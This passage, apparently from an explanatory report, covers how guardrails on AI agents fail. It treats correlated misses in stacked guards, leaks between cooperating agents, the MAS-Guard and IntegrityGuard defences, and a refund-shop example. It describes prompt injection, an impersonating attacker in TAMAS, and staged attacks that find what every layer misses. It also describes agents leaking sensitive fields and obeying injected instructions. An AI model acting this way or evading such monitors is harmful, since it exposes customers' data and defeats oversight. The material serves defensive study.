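Model size made little difference. UniGuard averaged 69.2% on the three unfamiliar benchmarks with 8 billion parameters and 68.7% with 0.6 billion. The choice of starting model could matter much more. After the same training on GuardZoo, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard had F1 scores of 66% and 37% for unsafe samples from unseen sources. That gap is larger than the roughly 20 points that RouteGuard gained over a single 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard.

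Training data had the largest effect in Pham and colleagues' experiments. Training on the varied examples alone raised the average F1 from 23.6% to 55.7%, and adding the two extra objectives raised it another 13 points. Records of agents' runs were the most valuable examples. Removing those of single agents lowered scores on ATBench and PolicyGuardBench by about four points each, while removing the prompts, replies or conversations lowered scores by less than half a point on any benchmark.

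A guard's training examples don't have to cover every risk. Zheng and colleagues trained one version of StepGuard only on harmful user instructions and on injections planted in outside data, then tested it on six other sources of risk. It judged 74.9% of cases correctly, compared with 76.8% for a version trained on all eight sources and 49.6% for the original model. Different risks to agents seem to have enough in common that one guard can learn much of what it needs from a few of them. This weakens the case for a separate guard for each risk, but not for guards that specialise in agents' actions.

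The written policy has a separate effect. When Pham and colleagues added examples with policies from PolicyGuardBench's training set to UniGuard's training data, its score on that benchmark rose from 64.8% to 70.3%, but its scores on the other two benchmarks rose by less than half a point. It had learned to apply policies of that kind rather than to detect harm better in general. Changing the text a guard receives can help without any training, as Uber's lists of allowed requests did. The shop could write its refund limit into the policy of a general or a specialised guard.

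## Do stacked guards miss the same things?

The tests so far score guards one at a time, but many companies run several at once and expect each to catch what the others miss. A second guard adds less when it fails on the same events as the first. Two language models often fail together, but a language model and a set of fixed rules seem to do so much less.

### The multiplication argument

The usual argument for stacking guards assumes that they miss attacks independently. Suppose the kettle shop's injection guard misses 25% of attacks, as in the first section, and the shop adds another guard that also misses 25%. An attack gets through only if both guards miss it, so if their misses are independent, the stack misses a quarter of a quarter, or 6.25%. Of 40 attacks, two or three would get through instead of ten. A third guard of the same quality would cut the share to 1.6%. If so, a company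 could build very good protection out of mediocre guards.

This arithmetic holds only if the guards' misses are unrelated, so that an attack that gets past one guard is no more likely than any other to get past the next. The misses may well be related. If both guards tend to miss politely worded instructions, the ten attacks that get past the first guard will mostly be polite ones, and the second guard will miss many of them too.

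The failure correlation, written r, measures how far the premise is wrong. For two guards that inspect the same events and have miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of harmful events that both miss is

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula involves no assumption about how the guards work, because it just rearranges the definition of correlation for two yes-or-no outcomes. As Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out, the multiplication argument is the special case in which r is zero. For the shop's two guards, the square root comes to 0.1875, which gives these results:

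| Failure correlation | Attacks that both guards miss | Expected number out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 10.0% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 15.6% | 6.25 |
| 1 | 25.0% | 10 |

If the two guards' misses have a correlation of 1, the second guard adds nothing. At any lower correlation, even a positive one, it still catches something. A negative correlation means each guard tends to catch what the other misses, so the stack does better than multiplying their miss rates would predict.

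The published rates for PromptGuard and AlignmentCheck, the two Meta guards discussed earlier, imply a correlation of about 0.17 between their misses. The estimate is rough because Meta reported how many attacks succeeded, not each guard's verdict on each attack.

### Two models compared with rules and a model

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured these correlations for guards that check an agent's proposed action before it runs. The test set contains 1,119 labelled actions, of which a guard should block 560, allow 379 and warn about 180. Yang counted misses on the 560 actions that should be blocked.

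One layer was the rule-based check from Yang's earlier AgentTrust system, which now has 174 text patterns. The other four, which Yang calls judges, were general chat models: GPT-5.5 and three sizes of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Each judge received the action, but not the user's request or the agent's earlier steps, and returned a verdict.

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. If their misses were unrelated, both would have missed about 6 of the same actions. They actually missed 29, so nearly half the actions that got past one judge also got past the other. Solving the formula for r gives

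r = (0.0518 − 0.0111) / 0.0943 ≈ 0.43

The rules missed 75 actions (13.4%), slightly more than either judge. But when Yang combined the rules with Opus, the stack missed only 7.

| Stack | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if unrelated | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

A company that looked only at the separate miss rates would probably pair Opus with Haiku. That stack would let through four times as many dangerous actions as Opus paired with the rules.

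### How many layers a stack is worth

Yang turns these results into a count of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of unrelated guards, each with the stack's typical miss rate, that would let through as much as the real stack does. For two guards,

n = ln P(both miss) / ln √(p₁p₂)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For Haiku and Opus, n is −2.96 / −2.25, or 1.32. The second judge is therefore worth about a third of a layer. For the rules and Opus, n is −4.38 / −2.13, or 2.06.

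Across all the pairs Yang tested, two judges counted as about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus one judge counted as about 1.9 to 2.1. The lowest possible value is usually a little above 1, because the more accurate of two guards already counts as more than one typical layer. For the pairs of judges, this minimum was 1.02 to 1.17, so in some pairs the second judge added almost nothing.

In these ranges, a verdict of "review", which passes the action to a person, counts as a miss because no one stopped the action. The miss rates above count it as a catch. GPT-5.5 returned "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, so its miss rate is 1.4% if "review" is a catch (the lenient count) and 9.8% if it is a miss (the strict count). Yang found that switching between the counts reversed five conclusions, and the lenient count favoured GPT-5.5 each time. On the lenient count, the ranges are 1.2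 to 1.6 for two judges and 1.8 to 2.1 for rules plus a judge. The strict count suits a team with nobody to read the flagged actions.

Adding a fourth judge helped less than adding the rules. On the strict count, the three Claude judges together missed 32 of the 560 dangerous actions. Adding GPT-5.5 caught 13 of those 32, while adding the rules instead caught 28. All four judges and the rules together missed only 2.

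Yang also found that a guard's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to other guards. Yang's extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on the strict count, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed, because the judges were already catching those actions. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions, yet it caught two or three that each group of three judges had missed. These results are too small to support a general rule about which patterns to write, but they do mean the shop can't tell from a vendor's score for a single guard how much safer that guard would make its existing stack.

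### Judges from different vendors

Buying guard models from different vendors may do little to avoid shared mistakes. Yang tested a fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on two of the three collections of actions in the test set. DeepSeek's pairs with the other judges were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for two Claude judges on the full set. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, which came from different vendors and had their verdicts collected by different methods, were worth 1.26 layers together. DeepSeek and the rules were worth 1.83.

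Language models make similar mistakes in other kinds of work too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models label the same 1,000 or so test items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. All nine were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were unrelated. The panel was statistically equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

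Programs written by different models also tend to fail on the same tests, according to a study of twelve models by Nogueira and colleagues that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been unrelated. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If that also applies to guard models, upgrading every guard in a stack could make each one more accurate but reduce the benefit of adding a second.

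These studies compare general models, and Yang did not test any small guard trained for one kind of risk. A text guard and an action guard from the previous section might share fewer misses than two chat models do, since they did well on different events. Checking this would require their developers to publish both guards' verdicts on the same events.

### What Yang's results leave open

The rule layer did well partly because Yang's test set suits it. It missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in the two collections that its developers used to tune or correct it. In the third collection, which contains the unfamiliar actions from the section on fixed rules, it missed 53%. A guard that misses half of all attacks will let through about half of what its partner misses, even if their failures are unrelated. The shop would get little from adding rules written for someone else's systems.

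Mixing the three collections may also hide some correlation. The unfamiliar actions make up only 87 of the 560, but they account for 46 of the rule layer's 75 misses. Within each collection, Yang found that the odds of a judge missing an action were 1.7 to 4 times as high, depending on the judge, when the rules had also missed it. Few actions got past both layers, so chance could explain these ratios, but they don't suggest that the layers fail independently.

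Yang did not show that the rules and the judges fail independently. Before collecting the final data, Yang decided to call two layers independent if a miss by one changed the odds of a miss by the other by less than a factor of two. None of the four pairs met this standard after correction for testing four pairs at once. For three of them, the test set was too small for any result to meet it.

The result was weaker on another team's collection of 558 risky command-line snippets, where every layer missed most cases. When rules were stacked with a judge, the overlap between their misses was about halfway between complete overlap and the level expected from unrelated failures. As before, pairs of judges overlapped more. Much of the overlap between rules and judges seemed to come from some snippets being harder than others.

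It is hard to prove that stacked guards fail independently, because a good stack misses so little that testing it produces very few joint misses to study. Engineers of safety-critical software have known about this problem for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates such software requires. A refund agent can tolerate far more failures than an aircraft, but a company has the same problem if it multiplies the miss rates of five guards and claims a combined rate of one in 100,000.

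### Why hard cases defeat several guards at once

Two guards can miss the same events even if they share no code, training data or vendor, simply because some events are harder to judge than others.

Suppose 90% of the planted instructions that reach the shop are easy to spot, and a typical judge misses 5% of them. The other 10% are hard, and a typical judge misses 60%. Each judge then misses 10.5% overall, the same as Haiku and Opus in Yang's test. Assume that within each group the two judges' misses are completely unrelated. They both miss 0.25% of the easy instructions and 36% of the hard ones, so the share of all instructions that both miss is

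0.9 × 0.0025 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 3.8%

Multiplying the judges' overall miss rates would have predicted that both miss 1.1% of the time. That estimate is too low because an instruction that one judge misses is probably a hard one, so the other judge is more likely to miss it too.

This argument comes from research on redundant software. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams write versions to the same specification, running the versions together, and taking the majority answer. Like stacked guards, this method, called N-version programming, relied on separately built parts rarely failing on the same inputs.

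Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out when the premise holds. They wrote θ(x) for the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two versions written independently both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

(E[θ])² is the joint failure rate predicted by multiplying the two versions' average failure rates, and Var(θ) is how much difficulty varies between inputs. Two versions therefore fail independently, on average, only if every input is equally hard. Making the versions more reliable doesn't remove the problem, because the average failure rate can be low even when a few inputs are very hard.

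Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of difficulty, so they tried distributions that seemed plausible. In one example, a majority vote among five versions cut the failure rate about a hundredfold, compared with more than 100,000-fold if the versions had failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would have taken 17 versions instead of five.

Knight and Leveson published the first careful experiment in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs, without consulting each other, to decide whether radar signals called for launching an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random tests. Most of the programs succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, but on 1,255 tests, more than one program failed. If the failures had been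 unrelated, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such tests.

Programmers working separately made some of the same mistakes. The programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The shared failures weren't confined to one university.

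Knight and Leveson offered unequal difficulty as one possible explanation and warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that the gain from using several versions may be smaller than the independence assumption predicts, not that several versions are useless.

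*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) found the same pattern in 48 programs that AI agents wrote from the same missile specification. In a million random tests, many of the programs failed together, often where the specification was hard or ambiguous. A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which is a useful gain but far smaller than if the programs had failed independently.

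The same line of research suggests why rules and a judge work better together than two judges. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions built by different methods and showed that using different methods makes simultaneous failures less likely. In the extended model, each method has its own pattern of difficulty across events, and the chance that both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of the two difficulties. The covariance is zero if an event's difficulty for one method is unrelated to its difficulty for the other, and negative if events that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

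If the shop in the example above paired one judge with a rule-based check that missed 13.4% of both the easy and the hard instructions, the stack would miss 13.4% of 10.5%, or 1.4%, as multiplying their miss rates predicts. Real rules have hard cases too, but those depend on whether anyone wrote a pattern for the action, whereas a judge's probably depend more on how innocent the action looks.

Yang estimated that 32% to 62% of the overlap between judges comes from some actions being harder to judge than others. Yang used the other layers' mistakes to gauge each action's difficulty, and the estimate varied with the choice of layers and how Yang counted "review". The rest of the overlap might come from something the judges share, such as similar training data, or from difficulty that the method failed to capture.

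### Seven guards around a chatbot

In the studies above, the researchers compared each guard's verdicts on the same events and inferred what a stack would do. Alotaibi and Ahmed also built a full stack of seven safeguards around a chatbot and attacked it as a whole. They used 100 harmful requests, three times each, in attacks that took the safeguards into account.

The safeguards included a guard model with 8 billion parameters, two filters that look for unusual text, and two probes (small classifiers that read the chatbot's internal activity). The other two were an added instruction that encourages refusals and a method that answers several altered copies of each request and goes with the majority.

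Without any safeguard, 74% of the attacks succeeded. The guard model alone cut this to 3%, and the majority method to 65%. The other five left it between 72% and 75%, which is no measurable change. The table compares each stack with its best member and with a predicted rate, which is the share of requests that got past every member when Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each one alone.

| Stack | Best member alone | Predicted from separate tests | Whole stack, measured |
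|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Both text filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| One probe and the added instruction | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| One text filter and the majority method | 65% | 59% | 66% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. The six-member stack did, but it let through 57% of the attacks, compared with the 47% expected from the separate tests, so it achieved less than half of the expected improvement. With the guard model included, the stack let through too few attacks for the test to distinguish it from the guard model alone.

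The prediction of 47% was already far more cautious than the roughly 14% that comes from multiplying the six success rates. The product is lower partly because each rate counts the requests the chatbot would have refused on its own as failed attacks, so multiplying counts the same refusals six times. A company that multiplies the attack success rates from several vendors' tests makes the same mistake, even if the guards fail independently.

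Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the remaining gap to interactions between the safeguards. The added instruction and the majority method change how the chatbot responds, which can alter what the other safeguards have to judge. These interactions also made the full stack refuse more harmless requests than the safeguards did separately. In this case, testing the safeguards separately made the stack look better than it was.

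Much of the correlation between the weaker safeguards reflects how easy each request was to get answered, rather than shared blind spots. Among the six weaker safeguards, the correlation between any two was 0.49 to 0.65. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on the chatbot with no safeguards, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.62. Adjusting for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected chatbot removed 71% of the association between the weaker safeguards.

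Most of those safeguards also blocked very few attacks. When all seven checked the same 800 attack prompts, one text filter and one probe blocked none, the other text filter blocked 7, and the other probe blocked 30. Two guards that almost never block anything will agree almost perfectly, so their correlation doesn't show how different their methods are.

Both protected models date from 2023. The main one, Vicuna-7B-v1.5, is a small model that refuses relatively few harmful requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more, and only 15% of attacks on it succeeded without safeguards. The six-member stack let through 6%, compared with a predicted 1% and 5% for its best member alone. All seven together let through none of 300 attempts. Difficulty explained only about a third of the association on this model, so the 71% found on Vicuna may be specific to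 that model.

The 57% is a poor guide to how a current agent would fare, because newer models refuse far more reliably and a refund agent faces planted instructions and unauthorised payments more often than requests for harmful information. The gap between the stack's predicted and measured performance is more likely to apply to current agents, because it appeared with both models, but nobody seems to have tested for it in a stack around an agent that uses tools.

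A single guard's strong results may not hold against other attacks either. The 8-billion-parameter guard model let through 19% instead of 3% when faced with a different kind of attack, although Alotaibi and Ahmed gave that attack far fewer attempts. McKenzie and colleagues (2026), whom they cite, showed that staged attacks can defeat a layered pipeline of safeguards. No attacker adapted to the guards in Yang's tests, so the figure of about two layers for rules plus a judge describes how the stack handles ordinary dangerous actions. An attacker who looked for actions that both layers miss could do much better.

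## Can checks on each component catch harm that spreads across agents?

The guards in a stack all inspect the same event, so they help only if that event looks wrong. When several agents share a job, each step can look acceptable even when the steps together cause harm.

Suppose the kettle shop pays refunds by emailed gift card when a customer's bank card has expired. On Monday, a thief who has a customer's order details asks the shop to change the email address on her account to his own. On Tuesday, he reports a broken kettle and an expired card, and the planning agent proposes sending a $60 gift card to the address on file. A guard on account changes would allow Monday's request because it is routine. A guard on the payment tool would then allow the gift card to go to the thief because the amount is normal and the address matches the account.

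Personal data can leak in a similar way. Suppose one agent tells a caller that member 4417 has paused deliveries until 14 August, and another gives him the member's name, Ann Reed, for a gift label. Neither answer reveals much, but a burglar with both could infer that Ann Reed is away.

In the tests below, guards on single components stopped most attacks that came in through a tool or a document. They often missed harm that depended on which agent was allowed to request or receive something. Catching this harm usually required a check that had information about the other agents.

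### Leaks that no single answer contains

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, built 119 scenarios like the one with Ann Reed. Each agent held its own table, such as one that matches customer numbers to names or one that matches them to purchases. No table was sensitive on its own. An attacking model, Qwen3-32B, questioned the agents one at a time and tried to combine their answers. It always followed a correct plan that the researchers supplied, so the results are close to a worst case. The agents had to refuse questions in scenarios that led to a sensitive conclusion and answer them in scenarios that led to a harmless one.

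The researchers gave the agents several defences. The table shows the share of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker learned none of the target information, and the share of harmless scenarios that fully succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B, sensitive blocked | Qwen3-32B, harmless succeeded | GPT-5, sensitive blocked | GPT-5, harmless succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reasons about its own table | 31.1% | 68.9% | 70.5% | 63.6% |
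| Each also has a list of sensitive combinations and past queries | 29.8% | 64.4% | 92.1% | 64.0% |
| Each also estimates what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8% | 57.1% | 94.2% | 61.6% |
| Each votes several times, and one vote can block | 97.1% | 57.4% | 81.1% | 65.6% |
| Agents share their query records and vote together | 86.5% | 70.2% | 88.0% | 66.3% |

With the simplest defence, the Qwen agents leaked something in 68.9% of sensitive scenarios and helped in 68.9% of harmless ones, so they weren't telling the two apart. Sharing records largely fixed this and, unlike the other strong defences, didn't reduce how often the Qwen agents helped in harmless scenarios.

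GPT-5 agents gained much less from sharing. An agent with the list and the past queries blocked 92.1% of sensitive scenarios on its own, and sharing didn't improve on that. A capable model can apparently infer a lot from its own part of the conversation. But it still needed a list of dangerous combinations, and someone at the shop would have to realise that a name plus a delivery pause belongs on it.

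There is also a mathematical reason why limits on each agent aren't enough. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) starts from a limit on what each agent's output reveals about that agent's own secret:

I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ

Here Oᵢ is the output of agent i, Sᵢ is its secret, and εᵢ is the limit. I is mutual information, which measures how much the output reduces a reader's uncertainty about the secret. In the paper's analysis, a chain of agents can leak much more than these limits suggest, because later agents reuse and transform what earlier ones produced.

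Checks on each agent can miss a leak that appears only when the agents' outputs are combined. Suppose a secret digit is 7. One agent publishes a random digit, 5, and another publishes the last digit of 5 + 7, which is 2. Either number alone leaves every secret digit equally likely, so both agents pass even a check that allows no leakage. Anyone with both numbers can work out the 7. According to *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, controls on single steps address this kind of leak less than any other kind.

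### Messages between agents

Many leaks between agents are much simpler. In the refund workflow, the planning agent needs the order total and the refund terms, but the database agent might send it the customer's whole record. If the closing email contains none of the extra data, a check on that email won't detect the leak.

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured how often this happens. They ran 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work on five models, for a total of 4,979 runs. They counted a leak whenever a sensitive field that the task didn't need appeared in a final answer, a message between agents or shared memory. Final answers leaked in 27.2% of runs and messages between agents in 68.8%. Messages leaked even without an attack, in 69.3% of those runs.

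In 41.7% of all runs, the final answer was clean but a message or the shared memory leaked. An audit of final answers would miss about 61% of the runs that leaked somewhere. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe 41.7% as the share of violations that such an audit would miss, but it is a share of all runs, including those with no leak.

Filtering the output doesn't reduce leaks inside the system. In a smaller test without attacks, an output filter cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 1% but left the leak rate inside the system at 31%. An instruction to respect privacy lowered that rate only to 29%.

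These figures need some discounting. The definition of a leak is strict, since both agents usually belong to the same company and nobody outside may ever read the message. The models are also old, and their leak rates differed widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 28.1% of internal messages and Mistral Large in 96.2%, so a newer model might do far better.

A guard on these messages needs to know who will receive them. The courier agent needs Ann Reed's address and the planning agent doesn't, so a rule that removes every address would stop deliveries. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) measured leaks in 485 scenarios with several arrangements of agents, including a coordinator with workers, a group of equals and a hierarchy. The share of runs with visible leaks stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% across arrangements. But disclosure to agents that weren't in the original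 two-agent version rose from 0% to as much as 52.2%.

The RECONS guardrail detects a protected value in a message, looks up whether the recipient may have it, and disguises or removes it only if they may not. RECONS cut unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to 29.3%, about the same as redacting every protected value (28.3%), but it preserved 94.1% of the permitted disclosures, compared with 20.5% for blanket redaction.

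RECONS checks single messages, but it needs someone to write a system-wide policy on which agent may receive which data. It failed to recognise the protected value in 95.5% of the remaining disclosures, so a better detector would help more than better rules about recipients.

### What agent frameworks check by default

Developers don't always have a place to put such a check. El Yagoubi and colleagues examined versions of LangChain, CrewAI, AutoGPT and MetaGPT, four popular toolkits for building agents. None had a built-in way to intercept messages between agents or monitor what agents write to memory. In a small test without attacks or defences, messages leaked in 28% to 35% of runs with each toolkit.

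In OpenAI's kit, agent-level guardrails cover only the start and end of a chain, so none of them inspects the database agent's report to the planning agent. OpenAI warns developers of this and advises them to put the check next to the tool that makes the change. A guardrail on the payment tool runs before and after every call, whichever agent makes it. A developer can also make the tool wait for a person's approval, and the run pauses even if the call comes from an agent nested inside another.

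Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets developers attach a check to one agent or tool, or register a plugin once to cover every agent, tool and model call in the application. One ready-made plugin screens user input and model output with Google's Model Armor service. The shop could therefore cover every step by registering one plugin. But a plugin that checks each call separately would still approve both of the thief's requests, because covering every step doesn't by itself give the plugin a record of what happened on Monday.

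### MAS-Guard's two layers

Kachuee and colleagues at Oracle designed MAS-Guard to combine checks inside each agent with checks on the system as a whole.

The local layer has three guards, each a set of instructions for the same 26-billion-parameter model, Gemma 4. Two look for injections, one in user messages and one in tool results. The third checks an action against the user's intent, but it judges only the kind of action. If the customer asked for a refund, it isn't designed to detect that the amount is $600 or that the money is going to someone else's account.

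The system layer starts from each agent's written charter. The shop's email agent might have one along these lines:

- Its job is to write to customers about their own orders.
- It accepts plain text and structured data.
- It must never include passwords or card numbers.
- It must not write to anyone the authorised task doesn't name.
- It may use the internet but may not run code.

A control plane, the software that manages the whole system, links each running agent to its charter and lists which agents may contact which. It uses plain code to check each message's route and format and the agent's capabilities, and a model to check the content against what the sender may send and the receiver may accept. If the database agent tried to contact the email service directly, the code could block the message without reading it.

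The strictest verdict from either layer applies, so a charter check can block a payment that the local guards allowed. The system needs no other model to settle disagreements, but a false block by any check is enough to stop an action. In the tested configurations, however, the control plane had 45 seconds to judge each event, and if time ran out, it logged the failure and let the event through.

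### What each layer contributed

Kachuee and colleagues tested MAS-Guard on six benchmarks with 6,615 attack cases and 1,850 harmless tasks. Four involve several agents. In ACIArena, malicious instructions spread from agent to agent. In TAMAS, the attacks include agents that collude or impersonate others. OmniLeak tests attempts to extract database records through a chain of agents, and AgentLeak is described above. The other two benchmarks test attacks on a single agent. The attacks in Agent Security Bench are meant to make the agent call a malicious tool, and those in OverThink use puzzles planted in documents to waste its computing time.

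MAS-Guard cut the attack success rate from 27.1% to 4.8% for agents running on GPT-5.6-Terra, from 30.6% to 4.2% for Muse-Glimmer-30B, and from 30.9% to 8.8% for Grok-4.3. The share of harmless tasks the agents completed fell by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points, within the preset margin.

They also switched the layers on and off for GPT-5.6-Terra. The overall rates below come from their paper. The other two columns split those rates by benchmark type and are calculated from the published results and the number of attacks in each benchmark.

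| Layers switched on | All six benchmarks | Several agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 14.0% | 38.1% |
| Structural rules | 26.4% | 13.3% | 37.4% |
| Content checks against charters | 21.7% | 5.5% | 35.3% |
| Structural rules and content checks | 22.0% | 5.1% | 36.2% |
| Local guards | 7.8% | 10.8% | 5.3% |
| Local guards and content checks | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Everything | 4.8% | 5.0% | 4.7% |

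Where several agents work together, the local guards removed less than a quarter of the successful attacks, while the content checks removed about 60%. The local guards look like the most useful layer by far in the overall column, mainly because more than half the attacks target a single agent and local guards are very good at stopping a planted instruction before the agent acts on it.

In one TAMAS run, an attacker claiming to be the director of e-learning turned a task about one student's quiz into a request for every student's records. The local guard allowed it because reading student records was a normal part of the job. The route, format and capabilities were also in order, but the content check blocked the request because the attacker claimed authority that nobody had given him.

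In an AgentLeak run, an assistant sent another agent an ordinary draft letter that contained a social security number, with a request to remember it. The local guards allowed the message, but the content check blocked it.

The content checks also made mistakes. In one harmless case, they blocked a request that contained only permitted fields because they classified it as collecting too much data.

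Structural rules barely changed the results, because most attacks in these benchmarks use permitted routes and ordinary formats. The rules can still help enforce firm requirements. In one run, they blocked a message solely because it contained a web address, which the charter forbade.

The charters helped the content checks considerably. An AI model wrote them after reading each benchmark's documentation and some sample cases, though not the test cases. For ACIArena, the charters prohibited the kinds of harm the benchmark tests, including disclosure of the made-up identity it uses. For AgentLeak, software filled in a new charter for every case from the benchmark's own lists of allowed and forbidden fields. These results therefore measure how well MAS-Guard enforces a policy that fits the threat closely. The shop would write one charter per role, which might not cover next month's customers.

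### MAS-Guard against other defences

Kachuee and colleagues ran eight other defences on the same benchmarks. The table shows those that noticeably cut attacks for GPT-5.6-Terra. To meet the researchers' standard, a defence had to keep harmless task completion at 47.9% or higher.

| Defence | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 50.0% |
| MAS-Guard | 4.8% | 48.4% |
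| FIDES, which hides untrusted data from the planning model | 8.2% | 43.3% |
| Delimiter, which marks untrusted text as data | 9.0% | 45.1% |
| ToolSafe's guard for tool calls | 10.6% | 40.5% |
| AgentDoG, which judges agents' runs | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 19.1% | 37.7% |
| LlamaFirewall | 22.1% | 48.5% |

The single-method defences that stopped the most attacks also stopped the agents from finishing their work. In one harmless OmniLeak task, a user asked for a list of departments to be emailed. AgentDoG 1.5 allowed the database query, then blocked the internal message that carried the answer. The email went out saying that the data was unavailable.

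LlamaFirewall, Meta's combination of an injection detector, a goal check and a code scanner, preserved harmless work but stopped less than a fifth of the attacks. It had stopped about 90% in Meta's own test on AgentDojo, but the new test was much broader. LlamaFirewall cut malicious tool calls on Agent Security Bench from 44.6% to 19.6%, but did nothing against OverThink's puzzles, which supplied about a third of all the attacks. On ACIArena and AgentLeak it lowered attack success by less than two percentage points, which is not surprising because it has no information about which agent may receive what. Kachuee and colleagues also ran its goal check on Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model than the Llama 4 Maverick that Meta tested, which may have weakened the check.

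FIDES deserves more attention than its overall score suggests. It stores untrusted text where the planning model can't read it and gives the model a reference instead. It let through 1.2% of attacks on ACIArena and none on AgentLeak, compared with 11.0% and 5.0% for MAS-Guard, and harmless work met the standard on both benchmarks. For GPT-5.6-Terra it fell below the standard only on OverThink, where an agent must read documents to answer questions. It also failed to reduce attacks on TAMAS. For leaks between agents, though, controlling where data can go worked better in this test than judging the content of each message.

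### How a small error grows downstream

One agent's error can also spread to the others, because they treat its output as evidence. If the shop's database agent wrongly reports that nobody has refunded order 1182, the planning agent, the payment check and the closing email will all rely on that report.

Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, measured this in a simulated finance company with seven agents. When a customer asks for a transfer, agents for policy, risk, fraud and compliance each examine it, and a program rejects the transfer if any required check raises a veto. The researchers ran each request twice from the same starting data, once normally and once with a fault inserted. They scored how far each agent's work departed from the normal run, then calculated

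amplification = deviation of all agents / deviation of the agents under attack

For example, if the altered agent deviates by 0.2 and three others each deviate by 0.2 in response, the amplification is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4.

| What the attacker altered | Amplification, no defence | Attack success, no defence | With LlamaFirewall | With IntegrityGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 3.9 | 58.0% | 32.7% | 25.3% |
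| Several agents that cooperate | 1.5 | 68.7% | 44.0% | 12.0% |
| Information that agents share | 1.6 | 70.7% | 50.0% | 4.7% |
| An agent or record with a delayed trigger | 1.5 | 60.4% | 39.6% | 8.2% |

Amplification was highest, at 4.6, when an attacker made the risk agent understate the risk of a transfer, and 88% of these attacks succeeded. Later agents used the risk rating to decide whether the request was legitimate, so one false rating undermined several checks that were supposed to be separate.

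Attack success is more informative than the amplification figure, which is a rough guide. Amplification tends to be lower when an attacker alters several agents, because their deviation counts in both the numerator and the denominator. Language models vary their wording from run to run, so some of the deviation in the other agents may not come from the attack. A defence can also lower the figure without reducing harm. In one scenario, IntegrityGuard lowered amplification from 3.4 to 1.5 while the total deviation stayed at 0.55, because the altered agent's deviation had risen.

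IntegrityGuard, the researchers' own defence, checks each component. When an agent finishes, a model compares its answer with the task it received and the results its tools returned. It blocks the answer if the agent switched to a different account, contradicted its own evidence or obeyed an injected instruction. In the shop, it would compare the database agent's "no earlier refund" with the record the database returned.

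IntegrityGuard worked well against altered shared information and delayed triggers, so a check on one agent can stop harm from spreading if it runs before the others use that agent's answer. It did less well against the understated risk rating, where half the attacks still succeeded. It also reduced the share of harmless requests the system handled properly, from 97–100% without a defence to 60–88%, depending on the type of attack under test. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model, and no attacker adapted to the defences.

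### Agents that belong to other companies

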